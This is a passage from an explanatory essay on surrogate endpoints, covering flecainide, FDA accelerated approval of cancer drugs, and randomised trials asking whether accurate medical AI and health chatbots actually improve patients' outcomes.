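Doctors may have applied CAST's result too widely. They now avoid giving flecainide to people with almost any structural heart disease, a category that includes thickened hearts and inherited diseases of the heart muscle. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that this extends the result well beyond the kinds of patients in the trial. Nearly four-fifths of those patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, only about a fifth had hearts that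 pumped normally, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which is particularly dangerous in tissue that is short of blood. The drug may be safer for patients with stable disease whose arteries have been reopened.

Some newer evidence fits this view. In one comparison of matched patients with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation (another kind of irregular heartbeat), 9.1 percent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 percent of those on a different class of drug. In another study, however, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on an alternative. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, and doctors may have given flecainide to healthier patients. The records from before CAST had also looked reassuring. Karakasis and colleagues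 accept that the new findings justify further trials but not yet a change in practice. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that researchers excluded these patients from trials after CAST, which is partly why such evidence has been slow to arrive.

### Approval first, proof later

In 1992, during the HIV epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, a formal route for approving drugs on uncertain surrogates. A company can start selling a drug for a serious disease after showing that it affects a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval. ICER's *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) counts 278 accelerated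 approvals between 1992 and 2021. Most of the recent ones were for cancer drugs.

*Proxy Praxis* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes two approvals that went badly. In one, the FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it lengthened the time before the disease progressed, then withdrew the approval after further trials found no effect on survival. The same surrogate seems to work better in advanced colorectal cancer, where the Institute for Progress calls it highly predictive. However, the relationship with survival that Buyse and colleagues found in ten colorectal trials was much weaker without one small trial.

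The second drug, aducanumab, clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. When the FDA approved it in 2021, several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline, whereas the evidence against bevacizumab's surrogate came after that drug's approval. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned in protest at the aducanumab decision. Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, restricted its coverage of the drug, which had a list price of $56,000 a year, and the manufacturer later took it off the market.

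### What patients gained from early access

Individual failures can't show whether the policy as a whole did more good than harm. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that for Medicare patients. They studied 90 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020, counting a drug separately for each disease the FDA approved it for.

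The researchers first estimated how many patients started each drug before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval, or before the end of 2020. Medicare's public figures show how many people took a drug but not for which disease, so the researchers used a private insurer's records to estimate the share of each drug's users who had each disease. They then used survival results from clinical trials to model how many of these patients would be alive each month with the new drug and with the control groups' treatment. They added up the differences to the end of 2022 to get the life-years gained.

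An estimated 178,708 patients got early access. Naci and colleagues sorted the approvals by whether randomised trials had found a statistically significant improvement in survival by late 2024:

| Effect on survival | Approvals | Patients | Extra Medicare spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit shown | 27 | 80,885 (45%) | $6.7 billion |
| No benefit shown | 30 | 86,085 (48%) | $11.9 billion |
| Unknown | 33 | 11,738 (7%) | $1.4 billion |

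Early access gained these patients an estimated 76,164 life-years, or about five months each on average. But three approvals produced 68 percent of it: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Melanoma patients gained about 1.6 years each, while breast cancer patients gained about 19 days. In the model, four of the 90 approvals shortened patients' lives.

Medicare spent $20.1 billion more than standard treatment would have cost, or about $263,000 for each life-year gained. American health economists often consider $100,000 to $150,000 a reasonable price for a year in good health.

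These estimates could be too high, because the researchers credited a drug with extra life whenever its trial results favoured it, even if the difference might have been chance, and left out any harm from side effects to patients the drugs didn't help. They could also be too low, because the researchers assumed no gain where they had no survival data and stopped counting at the end of 2022, when some patients who had benefited were still alive.

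An industry-sponsored study estimated a gain of 263,000 life-years for the whole United States. Naci's figure covers Medicare patients, who receive more than half of the country's cancer diagnoses. If younger patients gained at the same rate, the national total would be at most about 150,000 life-years. The choice of drugs and evidence may explain part of the remaining difference. Naci and colleagues say the industry-sponsored study excluded 47 percent of the eligible approvals and included survival results from non-randomised studies.

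Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, they examined the confirmatory trials behind 102 cancer approvals that the FDA granted between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to regular approvals. Only 34 of the trials showed that patients lived longer. The analysis left out 30 approvals that ended in withdrawal and 34 still awaiting a decision, so all 102 were approvals that the FDA had judged successful.

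Some of the drugs that didn't extend life may still have been worth taking, because patients care about more than survival. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement. On a European scale that also counts quality of life and side effects, 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored showed a high benefit.

### Why the uncertainty lasts

Many confirmatory trials start late, and they can't settle much until they finish. In Tibau's sample, 21 of the 102 trials had not begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Those approvals took a median of 5.6 years to become regular approvals, compared with 2.8 years when the trial was already under way. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* reports that some companies had not enrolled any patients more than a year after approval.

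Approvals whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival also tended to convert to regular approval faster, taking a median of 2.2 years against 3.7 for the rest. Patients are therefore exposed to the uncertainty of early access for longer when a drug is less useful. Breast cancer is an extreme example. The three approvals with evidence of a survival benefit spent an average of 16 months in the early-access period, while the other three spent 36. Most of the patients who got early access therefore took drugs without a known survival benefit.

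Even a finished trial may not measure survival. If the FDA approves a drug because tumours shrank by at least 30 percent in many patients, the company can then run a confirmatory trial that measures how long patients go before their cancer progresses or they die. Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) point out in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* that the FDA can accept this second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Both surrogates depend heavily on tumour size, and neither measures what happens to patients after their cancer progresses. The FDA converted 51 of the approvals in Naci's study, 26 of them on surrogate evidence alone.

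Survival takes longer to measure than a surrogate endpoint, and patients in the control group may switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses. This switching can hide a real benefit. Companies also have little financial reason to collect survival data. Naci and colleagues cite evidence that the prices of these cancer drugs do not rise to reflect a demonstrated survival benefit.

The FDA requires a confirmatory trial when it grants accelerated approval on a surrogate, but it also grants many drugs regular approval on surrogates without that requirement. Elbaz and colleagues counted 392 cancer approvals from 2006 to early 2023. About 305 relied on a surrogate, and only 115 of those were accelerated. Researchers later tested 147 of the surrogate-based approvals for an effect on survival and found a benefit in 38. A 2026 JAMA study, summarised in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization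 of accelerated approval in oncology*, found that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals based on surrogates.

Many surrogates used outside cancer lack the published evidence needed to judge them. Craven (2024), in *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*, reports on a review by Joshua Wallach and colleagues of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases on the FDA's official list. For 22 of them, the researchers found no meta-analysis (a study that pools several trials) linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. According to the Institute for Progress, only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. A missing meta-analysis doesn't mean that a surrogate is bad, and the FDA may have unpublished evidence, but doctors and patients can't check it.

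### The case for surrogates

Waiting for survival data can also lead to deaths. Accelerated approval has brought important drugs to patients about three years earlier, according to earlier research that Tibau and colleagues cite. One was imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. The FDA approved it in 2001, so Naci's total doesn't include the years of life it saved. Someone with advanced cancer may reasonably prefer a promising drug now to a proven one that arrives too late, although surveys of patients suggest that some would rather wait for better evidence.

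Surrogates can also work well. For example, the FDA treats blood pressure as a fully validated surrogate for stroke. Some useful trials might never happen without a surrogate. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* notes that a trial of a preventive treatment might have to follow people for decades, and few companies would pay for that.

The Institute for Progress also argues that surrogates affect companies' incentives to invest in research. Companies usually patent a drug early in its development, so each extra year of trials leaves them less time to sell it without competition. They routinely pay over $100 million for vouchers that shorten the FDA's review by four to six months. The think tank cites a 2015 study which found that private companies invested 112 percent more in research on blood cancers than on solid tumours. The FDA relied on surrogates for 92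 percent of blood cancer approvals, compared with 53 percent of solid tumour approvals. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

If that is right, some drugs exist only because companies expected to be able to use a surrogate. Naci's comparison leaves out the value of these drugs, since it assumes they would eventually have arrived without accelerated approval. But research spending is itself only a proxy for better treatment. Lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, had more approvals in Naci's study than any other type of cancer, yet those approvals added no life-years in the model. This may be partly because so many blood cancer trials have no control group, which makes a survival benefit impossible to measure.

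The Institute for Progress argues that the FDA demands too little evidence for old surrogates and makes new ones too hard to validate. In 2013, researchers began a project to get the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. The trials they needed had already measured bone density, but the FDA did not formally qualify it until December 2025. Duke Clinical Research Institute gives another example. Various treatments that slow the decline of kidney function also reliably delay kidney failure in different groups of patients, but the FDA accepts the rate of decline as a surrogate only in some settings. By contrast, cancer researchers widely use time to progression even though its link to survival is often weak.

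The think tank proposes funding the validation of surrogates as a public good. Any company can use a surrogate once the FDA has accepted it, so no company has much reason to pay for the work. Naci and colleagues, who are far more critical of accelerated approval, also want regulators to choose surrogates for which treatment effects have predicted survival across many trials.

### What would waiting have cost?

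If the FDA had held back all 90 drugs in Naci's study until it was ready to grant regular approval, Medicare patients would have lost roughly 76,000 years of life, which is a strong argument against abolishing early access. Even a stricter standard could have done more harm than good if it had blocked just one of the three approvals that produced so much of the gain.

But two-thirds of the extra money went on drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. If Medicare had paid for early access only to the 27 drugs that extended life, it would have spent $6.7 billion. Assuming those drugs produced nearly all the gain, this would have been about $90,000 per life-year, which is good value by American standards. The FDA could not have identified those 27 at the time, because all 90 had done well enough on a surrogate to win approval. A surrogate that better predicted which drugs would extend life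 could have avoided much of the cost without delaying the drugs that worked.

Faster confirmatory trials would help in the meantime. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life-year fell from about $263,000 to $179,000. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and in January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on when it would require this. Starting trials earlier may save less time than Tibau's comparison suggests, because companies may have started trials early for the drugs they had most confidence in, and those drugs might have reached regular approval sooner anyway. A faster trial also wouldn't show whether a drug helps patients if it measured only another surrogate.

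## Do accurate medical AI systems make patients healthier?

Companies can often start selling medical AI after showing only that its output is accurate. By contrast, before the FDA approves a drug on a surrogate endpoint, the company has at least shown that the drug changes something in patients' bodies. A few randomised trials have tested whether accurate AI output improves patients' health, with mixed results.

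### Sound advice in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help them at 16 clinics that a private company, Penda Health, runs in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to an AI tool while 51 worked without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

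The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As the clinical officer filled in the patient's record, it automatically produced advice and a coloured signal: green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

A panel of six family doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations and rated the AI group's higher on every measure. The AI group's records had 1.74 times the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network had also linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. These results alone would have made the tool look like a clear success.

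But they also phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted the treatment as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent).

The AI group seems to have done slightly worse, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, which can hide a benefit. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's, while another supplied 90 of the AI group's and 585 of the control group's. Suppose, in a made-up example with two clinics, that the AI cuts failures by a quarter at both, from 4 percent to 3 percent at the clinic with sicker patients and from 1 percent to 0.75 percent at the other. If three-quarters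 of the AI group and one-quarter of the control group go to the clinic with sicker patients, the overall failure rate is about 2.4 percent with the AI and 1.75 percent without it.

The researchers therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. It gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means they were roughly 23 percent less likely with the AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. Per 1,000 patients, the best estimate is five fewer failures, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

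One reason there was no large benefit may be that clinical officers often didn't follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified. At most 82 of those cases involved less sound advice, so in at least 634 the advice was sound and the officer presumably ignored some or all of it.

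Better notes also don't guarantee better care, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record without changing the patient's treatment. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Outcomes also had little room to improve, because 98 percent of the control group had no treatment failure. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards.

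GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might catch problems that it missed. A review of red alerts can't reveal those problems. But a newer model would not help much with the problems GPT-4o did catch unless clinical officers acted on the advice more often.

### Faster X-ray reports in England

In England, an AI system led radiologists to act sooner, but patients still waited just as long for the next step. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial of software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The trial included 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The software analysed X-rays throughout the trial but reordered the queue only on days the researchers chose at random.

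The median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34 with the reordering, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. But the median wait for a CT scan, which is more detailed, was 53 days with or without it. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients didn't start treatment significantly sooner, and their cancers were at similar stages in both groups.

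Thirteen hours is only about 1 percent of 46 days. If every later step had started 13 hours sooner, patients would have received their diagnosis about half a day earlier. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Someone has to tell the patient, book the CT scan, find a clinic appointment and arrange for specialists to discuss the case. England's health service aims to scan patients within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 477 of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial were done that quickly, although not all of the others followed a suspicious X-ray.

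Interim results had looked more encouraging. In late 2024, Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported a median time to CT of 27 days with the reordering and 32 without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers then had data on 2,750 CT scans from 68,647 X-rays. By the end they had almost five times as many scans from only about a third more X-rays, so the interim data probably left out many of the patients who waited longest. Time to CT is also only a proxy for time to diagnosis, and even in the interim data, cancer patients were diagnosed no sooner with the reordering (a median of 33.5 days, against 30 without it).

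The trial tested the software only as a way to order the queue, and the software may be more useful for catching cancers that radiologists miss. In 53 of the patients with cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist had reported nothing abnormal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged the X-ray. A second look at these X-rays might have helped some of these patients, but it would have taken a lot of work. The software and the radiologists disagreed about 28,261 X-rays, and experts who reviewed the disagreements found something that needed action in only 6,750.

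### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In breast cancer screening, clinics already routinely call a woman back for more tests if her image looks suspicious. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, assigned the mammogram to one or two radiologists based on that risk, and marked suspicious areas for them.

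The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this as "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". But the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the difference may well be due to chance.

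MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20 percent. The data made an increase of more than 18 percent unlikely, so the AI passed. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Doing about as well with much less work is useful in a country short of breast radiologists, but it isn't evidence that women are healthier.

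AI-supported screening also detected 29 percent more cancers. The published figures imply about 338 detections, compared with 262 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so may be cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, but detecting either kind raises it.

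Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for breast cancer deaths, so Prentice's doubts about counting advanced cancers instead of deaths apply here too. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), which is encouraging. However, these comparisons were only descriptive, and MASAI doesn't show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

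### Warnings that a hospital patient is in danger

The best evidence that medical AI can save lives comes from systems that warn hospital staff about patients at risk. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more in the record. One such system, CONCERN, uses these patterns to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. It shows the whole team the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list.

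*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 60,893 hospital stays in 74 hospital units in the northeastern United States, 37 of which were randomly chosen to display the icon. There were 181 deaths in the units with the icon (0.55 percent of stays) and 265 in the others (0.95 percent). According to NEJM Clinician, this amounts to one death avoided for every 250 patients.

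Staff seem to have acted on the warnings. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25 percent, and the average hospital stay was 6.6 days in the units with the icon and 7.2 days in the others.

The raw death rates probably exaggerate the benefit, because the control group included 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group included nine. After adjusting for time in intensive care, age, other illnesses and a few other differences, Rossetti and colleagues estimated that the risk of dying at any given time was 36 percent lower with CONCERN (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 47 percent).

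The study's method of counting deaths is another reason for caution. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so someone who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care was counted as a transfer and not as a death. Since CONCERN led to more transfers, more deaths could have gone uncounted in the patients it monitored. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the adjusted results imply roughly 100 extra transfers and 100 fewer deaths, and nearly all the extra patients transferred would have had to die.

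An earlier trial of 15,965 patients, treated by 39 doctors, also found fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns the doctor if the patient is at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the patients whose doctors received the warnings had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the rest. The risk of death was 17 percent lower with the warnings, but the confidence interval ran from 1 to 30 percent.

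Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, the only patients the software issued warnings about. They received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, though the researchers couldn't fully explain how the warnings prevented deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, included no other randomised trial that reported fewer deaths as its main result.

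In another trial, AI software checked electrocardiograms for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Doctors would normally follow up a warning with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, doctors ordered one for 17.1 percent of patients with the AI and 17.3 percent without it. Death rates were also nearly the same, at 4.3 and 4.5 percent, perhaps because the warnings didn't lead doctors to investigate more patients.

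Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, also found no benefit. On an 85-bed heart ward, they randomly assigned 10,422 hospital visits, in clusters, to beds with or without a display of the patient's changing risk score. Staff received training but were not told to respond in any particular way. The score was informative, since patients with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital twice as long on average as the others. But the display did not reduce the main outcome, a combination of deaths and emergencies such as cardiac arrest.

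It is hard to tell from this trial whether the display was useless. Staff moved 11 percent of patients into or out of beds with the display, and the researchers had to exclude these patients from the analysis. Staff tended to move sicker patients into beds with the display, perhaps because they found it useful, so the remaining patients in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. Keim-Malpass and colleagues counted both deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care as bad outcomes. In the CONCERN trial, unplanned transfers rose while deaths fell. If a warning system saves lives by getting patients into intensive care sooner, combining transfers with deaths could make it look useless or harmful.

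Studies without random assignment can easily mislead about whether medical AI helps patients. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compares patients whose doctors responded to an AI warning within 24 hours with patients whose doctors didn't. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06 percent of the first group and 2.07 percent of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the warning, before anyone had responded, would fall into the second group, making a quick response look more protective than it was. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a randomised trial of this kind of system.

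### Why did some systems help?

In the trials with fewer deaths, the AI flagged patients in immediate danger, and staff could respond straight away. The hospitals already had intensive care units, and moving a deteriorating patient there a few hours sooner can save their life. In LungIMPACT, radiologists reported sooner, but patients couldn't get earlier CT appointments. In Kenya, clinical officers could act on most of the advice immediately but often didn't, and most patients would have recovered anyway.

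So an accurate output seems most likely to help when it prompts staff to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, they can do it in time, and doing it makes a large difference to the patient. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a handful of trials whose results were already known. The trials also differed in their patients, diseases and software, and any of these differences could explain the results.

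The results for CONCERN and the heart ward display are hard to explain with any simple rule. Both systems showed staff a risk score without requiring a response, and both covered patients who might need intensive care, yet deaths fell only in the CONCERN trial. CONCERN's developers say it can predict deterioration 42 hours earlier than other leading systems, which would give staff more time to act. But the heart ward trial was much smaller, and many of its patients were missing from the analysis, so the two systems may not differ as much as the results suggest.

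Calling some trials successes and others failures also exaggerates the differences between them. The best estimate in Kenya was a 23 percent reduction in treatment failures, which is proportionally larger than the 17 percent reduction in deaths in the successful electrocardiogram trial. Only the electrocardiogram result was statistically significant, partly because that trial had about 600 deaths, while the Kenyan trial had only 196 treatment failures. Likewise, MASAI succeeded because it was designed to show that AI was no worse. The same numbers would have counted as a failure if the aim had been to show that AI reduced interval cancers.

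A better test of the explanation would vary the response and keep the AI the same. The LungIMPACT researchers want a suspicious X-ray to trigger a CT booking and a specialist referral before the patient leaves the department. A trial could randomly assign some hospitals to do this while others used the same software with the usual appointments. Comparing the two groups would show how much the slow response had been reducing the benefit.

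### The evidence behind products on sale

Most medical AI products have no trial like these. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was survival, serious illness, quality of life or something similar. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind.

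These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers relied on public databases and on trial links in the FDA's documents. They could have missed companies' private studies and trials that universities ran independently. They also didn't examine devices without AI, so the problem may not be specific to AI. Some products may not need a trial that follows patients for years. If software takes the same measurement as a technician in half the time, testing its accuracy and speed may be enough.

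Still, the rules give companies little reason to run such trials. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may never have been tested in a trial either. Insurers often pay for authorised devices whether or not they improve patients' health, so a company that runs a trial bears the cost and risks a bad result for little commercial gain.

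AI medical devices often lack even basic clinical testing. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 218 of which had no clinical performance study. Companies recalled 7.8 percent of those 218, compared with 2.6 percent of the devices that had one. After adjusting for some of the other differences between the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7 percent chance with one, but both estimates were very uncertain. Having a study also does not guarantee strong evidence. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, only 2 percent of the investigations behind these 903 devices were randomised trials.

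Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to demand evidence in stages. Before authorisation, a company would test its product on existing data from a varied group of patients. Around the time of authorisation, it would study at least 500 patients in normal clinical use. Afterwards, it would run a trial in several hospitals with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to patients. The researchers also suggest that hospitals keep lists of AI tools they have checked against local standards, as they do for drugs, and that insurers pay according to demonstrated benefit.

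Two thousand patients would often be too few to detect a modest benefit. The Kenyan trial had almost five times as many and still couldn't confirm or rule one out. Leaving the outcome trial until after authorisation also risks the long delays seen with accelerated approval.

Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who both work on AI in medicine, made a similar case in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that research funding may reward novelty and accuracy over evidence of benefit. They call for more randomised trials, for evaluations based on patients' outcomes, and for hospitals to keep monitoring AI systems after they start using them.

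AI changes quickly, so a product may be out of date by the time trial results arrive. That is a good reason not to assume the Kenyan result applies to today's language models. But much of what went wrong in these trials had little to do with the model, so a trial of this year's software can reveal problems that will remain next year. For example, a hospital that can't offer an earlier CT scan will have the same problem with newer software.

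## Do correct answers help the people who receive them?

The clinical officers in Kenya had medical training and still often didn't follow sound advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms usually has no training, and must decide what to tell it, judge the reply and choose what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage this. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

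### Advice about symptoms

Three doctors wrote ten descriptions, each of a patient with a health problem. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on what each patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each patient's symptoms.

The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Each person considered one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, one used Cohere's Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios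 and questions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without one | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The 47 percent comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) and were also more likely to name a serious one. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care.

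Naming a condition matters less than getting the right care, which the chatbots had no detectable effect on. So the trial is better evidence that they didn't help than that they did harm. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 for an online task, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and think harder about the reply.

### Where the answers got lost

When the researchers tested the models alone, they gave them the whole description of the problem. The participants had to describe the problem themselves, and the chatbots then mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 percent of conversations. Participants left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

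Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. In two other conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

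Correct suggestions were hard to pick out. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of them were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, so people did little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

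The researchers checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores on the questions for a scenario were largely unrelated to how well people did on that scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenario. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it doesn't test either of the steps where correct answers were lost.

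The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied too little. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing what to do, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often real people did.

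These comparisons are between scenarios, but a developer choosing between models needs to know whether the model with the better score also helps its users more. Three models are too few to show that, and the available evidence is discouraging. On their own, GPT-4o chose the best course of action in 64.7 percent of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent, yet neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

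### Would newer models do better?

The study's data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. A newer model might ask better questions and so recover some of the information users left out. It might also give better advice about where to seek care, since the old models were right only 56 percent of the time even when given the full description. But the old models could already name a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, so more medical knowledge would hardly have helped with that part of the task.

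In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers answers the objection by pointing to studies in which newer chatbots seem to have the same problems. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a recent test in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, 60 cases written by clinicians and varied in 16 ways. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 51.6 percent of the emergencies, according to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*.

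That result is worrying, but it differs from Bean's. No members of the public took part, so it shows that the chatbot's advice was often wrong, whereas Bean's participants often failed to benefit even when the advice was right. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such triage failures to how researchers set the test.

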